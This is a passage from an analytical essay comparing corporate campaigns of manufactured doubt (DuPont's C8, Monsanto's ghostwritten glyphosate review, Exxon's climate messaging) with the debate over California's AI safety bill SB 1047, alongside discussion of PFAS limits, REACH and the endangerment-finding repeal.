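It found no probable link with most of the other conditions it examined, including birth defects, so the defects in the two babies at DuPont may have been a coincidence. DuPont should still have disclosed this evidence, because no one in 1981 could have known whether the defects were a coincidence.

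According to Gaber and colleagues, more than 3,500 people later received a total of $670.7 million for their injuries, about 40 times the value of the EPA settlement. But the money came decades after the first warnings, and the victims could prove causation largely because an earlier lawsuit had funded the research.

### American limits in 2026

The EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in April 2024. The limits are 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 parts per trillion each for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX (Jones 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*).

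The rule also covers mixtures of those three and a fourth chemical, PFBS. A utility divides the concentration of each by its reference level and adds the results, and the total must not exceed 1. The reference level for both PFHxS and GenX is 10 parts per trillion, so water with 6 parts per trillion of each has a total of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. It fails, although it meets both individual limits. Ethyl Corporation had wanted the courts to reject such addition for lead.

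On 18 May 2026 the EPA proposed two changes to its 2024 PFAS rule. National Law Review's *EPA Advances New PFAS Actions* explains that the first would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but let eligible utilities apply to delay compliance from April 2029 to April 2031. To qualify, a utility would have to show that it could not comply on time and that waiting would not create an unreasonable health risk. The second would remove the limits for the remaining chemicals and for mixtures. The EPA had finalized neither change by 21 November 2026, according to Jones, so the rule still applied.

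The agency's stated reason for removing those limits is that it had adopted them by an unlawful procedure, and it has promised to evaluate the chemicals again. This legal argument doesn't depend on misrepresenting the science, but it could still leave people without the limits for years, as the benzene decision did to workers.

### Who wrote the glyphosate review?

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of its safety by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

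In 2017 lawyers for people with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, made Monsanto's internal emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee proposed that Monsanto save money on a new paper by doing the writing itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way.

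The journal retracted the review in late 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked it to. Nestle (2026), in *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*, quotes the journal editor's reasons: Monsanto employees may have helped write the paper without being named as authors, the authors may have taken undisclosed payments, and their conclusions about cancer rested only on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other long-term studies existed. Nestle takes the notice to mean that the editors were convinced the authors had been paid, but the notice is more cautious about both payment and authorship.

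Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that anyone hid Monsanto's role. It points out that the acknowledgments thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for discussions. But a reader would not have guessed from this that Monsanto staff might have written the text. Williams's college told *Science* in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he broke its rule against ghostwriting. The email is strong evidence against Monsanto, since its author had no obvious reason to invent the story, but it doesn't show which passages the company wrote.

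More than 60 toxicologists and other researchers, including Helmut Greim, want the journal to reverse the retraction (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*). Greim has a direct interest in how journals treat such cases, because one of his papers is among the two under investigation, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Even so, the reasons Nestle quotes from the retraction notice do not include fabricated results.

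Regulators and researchers cited the 2000 review widely, and it had 614 citations by the time the journal retracted it. According to the retraction notice, it had "a significant impact on regulatory decision-making" over decades. Retraction Watch reports that policy documents kept citing it without criticism after the emails came out. Citations do not show how many decisions would have been different without it. In *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), The New Lede reports that the EPA said it had reviewed more than 6,000 studies and would not rely on the retracted paper in its next assessment. Kaurov considers the two papers now under investigation more important to regulators than the retracted one.

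Monsanto also responded when IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015. *INDRA (2026)*, a paper about an archive of industry documents, cites a December 2015 Monsanto file about an expert panel, labelled as a response to IARC. The panel published its reviews in 2016. A 2018 correction to one of them disclosed that William Heydens of Monsanto had reviewed the first draft.

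### Authorship and cancer are separate questions

IARC's classification conflicts with the views of the EPA and the European Food Safety Authority, which have both considered glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in people. The disagreement arises partly because IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while the EPA considers the exposures people are likely to have. IARC relies on publicly available research, whereas the regulators also count studies that companies submit and often do not publish.

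Monsanto's conduct does not settle this disagreement. Suppose an independent reviewer would call a safe chemical safe 90% of the time and a harmful one safe 30% of the time. A verdict of "safe" then triples the odds that the chemical is safe (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3), so a reader who began at 50% should move to 75%. If the manufacturer wrote the review, and would have called a safe chemical safe 99% of the time and a harmful one safe 95% of the time, the odds barely change and the same reader should move only to about 51%.

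Someone who learns that the manufacturer wrote the review should therefore go back from 75% to 51%, but this alone is no reason to conclude that the chemical is dangerous. Proof that a company hid bad results would be different, because the hidden results are evidence about the product. The DuPont files contain such evidence. The reasons given for retracting the glyphosate review mostly concern who wrote it and which studies it left out.

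### Does reversing the burden help?

A common remedy for manufactured doubt is to make companies show that their products are safe. Congress took a step in that direction in 2016, when it rewrote the 1976 Act. The EPA can now order the tests it needs to assess a chemical without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before a company may start making it. Under the old Act, a company could go ahead after 90 days if the agency did nothing. Chemicals already in use stay on sale while the EPA assesses them, a few at a time.

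The European Union went further with REACH, its main chemicals law, which took effect in 2007. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year must register it and submit safety data. Registration is a weaker check than drug approval because the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) confirms that each file is complete before accepting the registration, but examines the quality of the data in only some files.

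| Rule | Who produces the safety data | What happens when data are missing |
|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law, 1976 | The maker, if the EPA can justify a test | Sales continue |
| US chemicals law since 2016 | The maker, on the EPA's order | Existing chemicals stay on sale; new ones can be held back |
| REACH | The maker, before registration | No registration, but sales usually continue if gaps emerge later |
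| US pesticide law | The maker, before approval | The EPA can refuse approval |

In every row, the manufacturer produces the data. The data submitted under REACH have often been poor. Citeline's *ECHA Report* records that ECHA checked 183 files in 2016 and asked for more information in 168 cases, or 92%. That rate overstates the general problem because the agency often picks files it suspects are inadequate. But two German agencies found that only 31% of chemicals produced in high volumes had compliant files, according to the Food Packaging Forum. In Britain, which now runs its own version of REACH, HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* counts 13 completed checks, six of which led to draft decisions, but that is too few checks to estimate a national rate.

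Not all of these failures are deceit. Small firms can misunderstand the requirements, and most companies supplied the missing information when ECHA asked. But a firm has little reason to hurry when it saves money on testing and can sell in the meantime. For years the law required ECHA to check only 5% of files in each tonnage band. In 2019 the European Commission announced in *Chemicals* that it wanted many more checks, and the minimum later rose to 20%. According to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), data quality was still a problem in ECHA's latest report on the law. In April 2026 the Commission dropped its plan to fully revise REACH. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the commissioner responsible said companies needed legal certainty. Smaller amendments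 may still follow.

Drug makers face a stricter version of the reversed burden, and researchers have compared the studies they sponsor with others. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of other studies favoured a product, about 76% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, though Cochrane rated that evidence as low quality. The review had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

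Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would produce some of this gap without any bias. That explanation is incomplete, because Cochrane also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones. Yet the sponsored studies did about as well on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment).

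A trial can pass those checks and still mislead, for instance if it compares a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Lisa Bero, senior author of the Cochrane review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that sponsors can influence a study through its design and the framing of its question. Bero also co-wrote the PFAS study and the count of tobacco reviews, so these findings share an author.

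The gap is much smaller in drug research than in reviews of second-hand smoke, where authors with industry links were about seven times as likely as others to find no harm. The comparison is rough because the drug figure covers original studies rather than reviews. Drug regulators can also demand the full data behind a trial, which may discourage the worst distortions.

Reversing the burden of proof removes the profit from delay but rewards companies for producing evidence that looks favourable. Like the harmless product tested against twenty diseases, a useless drug put through 20 trials has about a 40% chance of at least one false result that its maker can present as a success. Regulators can guard against this by requiring companies to register every trial in advance, because one success is weak evidence once regulators know about the other 19 trials. American law has required registration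 for many drug trials since 2007. Pesticide makers also need approval, but that requirement did not stop a company from helping to write a journal review.

Under the C8 settlement, DuPont paid for the research but could not choose the scientists alone or withhold their findings. A regulator could do something similar by charging manufacturers a fee and commissioning the tests itself. It would need enough skilled staff to design the tests, and companies could fairly object to paying for ones they thought badly designed. Tests done before a product went on sale also could not reproduce the panel's best evidence, which came from people who had been drinking the contaminated water for years.

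## Climate change: disputing a forecast before the damage is visible

Oil companies disputed a forecast, whereas smokers were already dying when cigarette companies began to dispute the evidence. In the late 1970s Exxon's scientists told their managers that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, almost two decades before anyone could confidently detect a human effect on its temperature. Anyone disputing a forecast can truthfully say, for years, that the harm has not appeared. The most serious fears about AI also concern harms that nobody has yet seen, which makes climate change the closest of the historical cases to the AI debate.

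### What Exxon's scientists projected

In July 1977, the Exxon scientist James Black showed the company's Management Committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Two years later, according to an internal document, the most widely held theory was that the trend in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050".

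Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of such forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company staff and found 16 temperature projections, dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic co-authors, and had taken the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues digitised the graphs and compared each projected trend with the trend later observed, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero.

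A forecast can fail because its physics is wrong or because its author misjudged how much fuel people would burn. A second test separated the two by measuring warming against the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, called radiative forcing. For carbon dioxide the forcing, in watts per square metre, is

F = 5.35 × ln(C₁ ÷ C₀),

where C₀ and C₁ are the earlier and later concentrations. Doubling the concentration gives 3.7. A model passes this test if it has the right amount of warming for each unit of forcing.

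Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test (63%) and 12 passed the second (75%). Several of the 16 were high and low versions on the same graph. When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 passed the first test (83%). Their headline range of 63% to 83% comes from these two ways of counting. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government models.

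They also gave each projection a skill score. In simplified form,

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of a forecast of no warming).

If the world warms by 0.18°C a decade, a forecast of 0.21°C scores 83% and a forecast of 0.36°C scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, and the ones from its own models averaged 72%. The independent models averaged 69%. The company's earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming by so much that a forecast of no change would have scored better.

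In 1982, nobody at Exxon could know that the company's forecasts would prove accurate. Supran and colleagues put the uncertainty in the average of the company's projections at ±21%, but the scientists were less sure of any single forecast. An internal document from 1982 estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.3 to 3.1°C, a range of about ±40%. The same document reported "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", with none expected before 1995. These doubts were honest, but the estimated range did not include zero warming.

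In ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, the company's scientists estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

The wait was long because early warming was small compared with natural swings in yearly temperature. Suppose those swings have a standard deviation of 0.15°C. Warming of 0.2°C a decade would then take 15 years to reach 0.3°C, or two standard deviations. A regulator who insisted on visible warming would have waited those 15 years while carbon dioxide accumulated, some of which stays in the air for many centuries.

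### What newspaper readers saw

When journalists published Exxon's internal papers in 2015, ExxonMobil accused them of quoting selectively and challenged the public to "read all of these documents". In response, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) classified 187 documents by whether each acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused. The documents included 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) from *The New York Times*.

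The researchers counted doubt that the world was warming as reasonable in anything published up to 1990, and doubt about the human cause as reasonable up to 1995, the years in which the IPCC reached each conclusion. Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. The internal figure is based on just 20 documents.

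Senior executives made similar claims in person. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Going from 450 to 600 is about 0.42 of a doubling, so Exxon's own range from 1982 implies an extra 0.5 to 1.3°C of warming. That range is wide enough to justify calling the models imprecise, but it does not support the claim that nobody really knew how the effects would differ.

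ExxonMobil's vice-president for research, Vijay Swarup, published a rebuttal in 2020. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* gives his main objections. He argued that the Harvard researchers had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's internal papers, although the two firms were separate until 1999. He also complained that they had examined only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had assembled.

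The first objection has force, because what Exxon knew cannot show that Mobil was lying. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers it with a Mobil status report from 1983. The report said that doubled carbon dioxide might warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that governments might then restrict fossil fuels. It also noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", which was fair at the time. After the merger, ExxonMobil ran advertisements of its own, including one in 2000 that dismissed a government climate assessment as based on "unreliable models".

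To answer the second objection, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives and found 1,448 advertisements, most of them irrelevant. Of those published from 1989 to 2004, 39 took a position on whether people were warming the planet, and 28 of the 39 (72%) expressed doubt. That is lower than the original 81%, so the first collection may have slightly over-represented advertisements expressing doubt, but the larger search still supported the finding.

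Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Swarup cited a critical review written "at ExxonMobil's request" without mentioning that the company had paid for it. A Rockefeller charity helped fund the 2017 study, and Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies.

*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* quotes the company's defence against the later study, which was that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. Supran and colleagues would agree, since they claim that Exxon knew as much as outsiders did. DuPont kept its evidence about C8 in its files, but Exxon's scientists published many papers, so the public could have learned the truth without a whistleblower. The company misrepresented the science to people who did not read journals. A 1988 Exxon memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. That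 was defensible at the time, but much harder to defend by 2005, when Raymond told a television interviewer that the science could not determine whether people were causing the warming.

### Coalitions, think tanks and memos

Other organisations did much of the public arguing, and they did not all dispute the same thing. In 1991 coal and electricity companies set out to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", according to a document published by the Senate Budget Committee. In one of their radio advertisements, the broadcaster Rush Limbaugh wrongly told listeners that Minneapolis had grown colder. The campaign lasted six months. The public relations executive in charge, quoted by Global Policy Forum, thought the advertisements were too crude and decided to rely more on "our contrarian scientists".

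Three eminent physicists founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank, in 1984 to defend President Reagan's missile shield, and in 1989 it turned to the climate. It accepted that the world had warmed but attributed the warming mainly to the Sun. One founder, Frederick Seitz, had earlier run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. His career shows how the same people could move from one dispute to another, though it is not evidence about whether the Sun caused the warming.

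The largest of the groups was the Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed in 1989. According to Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, the coalition disputed the science, commissioned economic studies, ran public relations campaigns and lobbied. It encouraged people to doubt both that humans were causing warming and that preventing it was affordable.

In 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who helped lead the Global Climate Coalition's science committee, drafted a primer for members. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes his assessment that the sceptics' theories raised interesting questions but offered no "convincing arguments against the conventional model". The coalition removed the section containing this assessment before releasing the primer. In the same month its bulletin promoted the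 idea that warming was natural and cited Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen, two of the scientists whose work Bernstein had found unconvincing. The coalition was free to disagree with its adviser, but no rebuttal of Bernstein appears in this account, and the bulletin's readers had no way to know that he had rejected the theories.

The next year the coalition attacked the IPCC. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *Broad Consensus or “Scientific Cleansing”?*, describe an organised effort to discredit the panel's second assessment, which had found a human influence on the climate. The coalition and its allies alleged that the panel had improperly altered a chapter to remove doubts, and Seitz made the same charge in *The Wall Street Journal*. The charge gave readers a reason to distrust the panel's conclusion without following the physics. The IPCC's defenders replied that the chapter's author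 had revised it in response to reviewers.

In April 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drew up a communications plan against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required rich countries to cut emissions. Exxon and Chevron took part. The group wrote that it would achieve victory when average citizens and the media "recognize uncertainties in climate science". It proposed to recruit and train scientists who had not been prominent in the debate. The group was asking people to accept that the science was too uncertain to support a treaty, which is easier to believe than the claim that no warming is taking place. The plan leaked within weeks. How much of it the group carried out is disputed.

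In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to make "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He warned that the scientific debate was closing against them, and that voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled. He wanted the public to doubt that scientists agreed. His reasoning resembles that of the Brown and Williamson memo of 1969, although his clients were politicians with no product to sell. Luntz later said he had been wrong about the climate.

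### A law that accepts forecasts

American air pollution law allows regulators to act before damage occurs. Under section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act, the EPA must set limits for new vehicles if their emissions contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress adopted that wording in 1977, a year after the leaded-petrol ruling held that the EPA could find a danger without proof of actual harm. The agency still bears the burden of proof, but it can meet that burden with a well-founded forecast.

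In 2003 the EPA nonetheless refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because of scientific uncertainty. The Supreme Court overturned the refusal 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and that uncertainty excused the agency only if it was so profound that the agency could not make a reasoned judgment. So some doubt, which was all that the 1998 plan required, was no longer a legal reason for refusing to regulate.

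Two years later the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger present and future generations. This "endangerment finding" supported vehicle standards under three presidents, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Opponents sued repeatedly, but AP's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule* (2026) reports that the courts rejected every challenge.

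### Withdrawing the finding

President Trump ordered a review of the finding on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July the Department of Energy published a report by five scientists and economists sceptical of mainstream climate policy. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had previously run an oil-services company, had chosen them. The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models exaggerate the warming, that it will do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that American emissions cuts would have too small an effect to detect. On the day the report came out, the EPA cited it in support of a proposal to withdraw the finding.

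More than 85 climate scientists responded with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the five of citing evidence selectively and misrepresenting other people's research. The report was right on some points, such as the lack of a clear long-term trend in hurricanes striking the United States, which mainstream assessments also describe. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, concluded in their own assessment that September that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger.

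The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, by which time it had changed its argument. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives two grounds, neither of which depends on warming being harmless: that Congress never authorised the agency to regulate vehicles to address global climate change, and that vehicle standards are futile because they "cannot have any material impact" on the problem.

The futility argument is a version of the argument about separate sources that Ethyl Corporation lost in 1976. If thirty groups of polluters each produce about 3% of the world's emissions, a regulator can call every one of them immaterial. The argument is stronger as a claim about value for money, since a rule that costs a lot and achieves little is a bad one. The EPA says the repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs, but a fair comparison would also count the extra fuel drivers buy and the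 damage from the emissions.

Health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, and 24 states followed in March. ECNS's *U.S. states contest Environmental Protection Agency's rollback of greenhouse gas endangerment finding* (2026) reports that the states argue the agency has revived a reading of the Act that the Supreme Court already rejected and has ignored decades of evidence. It also reports a Harvard institute's warning that a win for the EPA could permanently prevent future administrations from regulating greenhouse gases from transport. Better evidence could not undo such a ruling, so it would outlast any doubt about the science.

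The case has moved slowly. In April the appeals court in Washington set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. By mid-August it still had no timetable for them, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog hostile to climate regulation. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, suspects the judges of stalling until a Democratic president can reverse the repeal in 2029. The repeal has been in force since 20 April, so carmakers currently have no federal greenhouse gas limits to meet. Limits on power plants and the separate fuel economy rules remain, according to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*.

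### From "not happening" to "too costly"

Histories of the subject often describe a retreat in which the industry first denied the warming, then denied causing it, and finally objected to the price of stopping it. The record is less tidy:

| Year | Source | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Exxon strategy memo | Put more emphasis on costs and "political realities" |
| 1991 | Coal and electricity campaign | Warming is a theory, not a fact |
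| 1995 | Global Climate Coalition bulletin | Warming is likely to be natural |
| 2005 | ExxonMobil's chief executive | Science cannot tell whether people are the cause |
| 2007 | ExxonMobil advertorials | Climate change poses "risks", but the science is complex |
| 2026 | EPA | The law gives no power to act, and acting would be futile |

Cost was one of the arguments from the start. In its first year, the Global Climate Coalition commissioned a study of the cost of cutting carbon emissions by 20% within a decade. The contribution of the other two arguments changed over time. Supran and Oreskes found that, of the 15 ExxonMobil advertorials from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused warming, 14 did so only by implication, usually by discussing ways to cut emissions. Thirteen of the 15 used the word "risk", which acknowledges possible harm without admitting its cause.

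"Not caused by us" also acquired a second meaning. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) found that the company stressed consumers' "demand" for energy. This account accepts that people are warming the planet but holds the company's customers responsible. It is partly true, and temperature measurements cannot refute it.

### How much of the delay did doubt cause?

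Brulle concludes that the Global Climate Coalition played an important part in obstructing climate action. In a broader review, Brulle (2020) found that organised opposition had successfully influenced public perceptions and political action. Both judgments cover lobbying and economic campaigns as well as disputes over science, so they don't isolate the effect of doubt. The industry's willingness to fund the coalition is also weak evidence of that effect. According to Grist's *how the global climate coalition derailed climate action*, the coalition spent between $500,000 and $2 million a year, which such companies could risk even if the chance of success was small.

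Money and fairness were central to some of the clearest political defeats. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new commitments. Many of the senators who voted for it accepted the science. In 2010 a bill to cap emissions failed in the Senate, although ExxonMobil's advertisements had softened by then and the EPA had made its endangerment finding. Ideology mattered too. In Brown University's *Understanding Delay on Climate Change* (2020), the sociologist Timmons Roberts traces the opposition partly to a libertarian movement that had resisted federal intervention for almost a century.

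Doubt still matters, because campaigns that raise doubt and campaigns that stress cost strengthen each other. Under the earlier threshold, p > B ÷ (B + H), a senator who thinks the harm from failing to act (H) is three times the loss from acting needlessly (B) will act if she puts the probability of danger (p) above 25%. Suppose she puts it at 90%. A campaign of doubt that lowers her estimate to 40% will not stop her. A campaign about cost that instead triples her estimate of B will not stop her either, since the threshold rises only to 50%. If she believes both campaigns, her 40% falls short of the 50% threshold and she votes no.

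Both campaigns were needed to change her vote, so whichever one we imagine removing first will seem to be the one that changed it. For the same reason, a historian cannot divide the decades of American delay into a share for doubt and a share for cost. The 95 to 0 vote suggests that the Senate would have rejected Kyoto even if it had no doubts about the science. Doubt is more likely to have made the difference for cheaper measures, such as a modest carbon tax or an earlier limit on vehicles, but we can't know how those votes would have gone without it.

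## California's SB 1047 and the argument that AI risks are speculative

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill was meant to prevent disasters that no AI system had yet caused, such as those involving weapons of mass destruction or crippling cyberattacks. Many opponents called these dangers hypothetical, much as oil companies had done with global warming. But there was more room for honest doubt about AI than there had been about the climate, because Exxon's scientists knew roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, and nobody in 2024 could make a similar estimate of the danger from added computing power.

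### What the bill required

The bill covered only the largest models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

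The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a written safety plan with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General and could not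 punish employees who reported dangers.

Besides requiring testing and paperwork, SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would have had to produce the evidence and judge the risk, but would not have needed an agency's approval before release. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the developer's judgment was wrong. The largest fines would have applied only to violations that caused injury, damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

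### What the opponents said

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, wrote, "These harms are theoretical," and added that nobody had misused the kind of model the bill covered to cause mass casualties. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists eight signatories of what appears to be the same letter. NetChoice also cited research that language models cannot acquire new skills by themselves and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is right, it does not answer the case for the bill, because a person can misuse a model that cannot learn by itself. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the policy director of the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the bill a product of "science fiction fantasies".

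Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a more careful case in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Her source was a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who had found too little research to measure how much danger openly released models add. Lofgren's summary makes that danger sound small rather than unknown.

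Lofgren also argued that the tests needed to enforce the bill did not exist. She was largely right, but that point weakens her first argument, because poor tests are one reason evidence of danger might be scarce. After the Assembly amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still found a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law, but they welcomed its public reporting requirements and whistleblower protections.

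OpenAI (2024), the best-known developer, objected to SB 1047 without arguing that AI risks are speculative. It supported the aim of safe development and treated AI-assisted weapons as a matter of national security that federal agencies should handle. It warned that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied, in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that the company had not criticised a single provision. That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing rules about weapons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements "premature" and said they duplicated federal work.

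Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the bill would burden start-ups and help China catch up. The firm called the benefits to California "essentially nil", because federal law already punishes people who make bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker, usually after the attack, whereas the bill was meant to stop developers from supplying the means. Most of the firm's argument is ordinary lobbying about a rule's drawbacks, not manufactured doubt.

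The most specific complaints were about the bill's design. A Meta vice-president, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, said there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill required. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, wanted the legislature to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished its standards. Mozilla (2024) and two other organisations that promote open AI models feared that developers would stop sharing their models because they might be liable for what others did with copies.

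Some of these criticisms improved the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had objected that executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, and that competitors could obtain confidential safety reports through public records requests. The final text has no perjury clause and exempts the safety plans and audit reports from public records law. Other criticisms were wrong. The firm said at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But its figures were for the total computing power used to train those models from scratch, while the threshold applied to further training of a model the bill already covered.

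The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) was still accusing the bill of "demanding unrealistic guarantees" on 6 September, a week after legislators passed a version that required "reasonable care". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that even an earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" and explicitly stated that this did not mean full certainty. Misdescribing a bill may mislead legislators as badly as misdescribing a study, but it is different from manufacturing doubt about whether a product is dangerous.

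Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it focused on the largest models, when small specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored where a system was used (Newsom, 2024). He said that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said the veto left the companies facing no binding restrictions.

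### "Marginal risk" and evidence-based policy

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a December 2024 article that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. In Casado's view, the discussion still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals".

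The idea itself is sound. If a model repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, banning the model will not prevent an attack. In its simplest form,

marginal risk = chance of harm with AI − chance of harm with existing tools.

SB 1047 already excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model.

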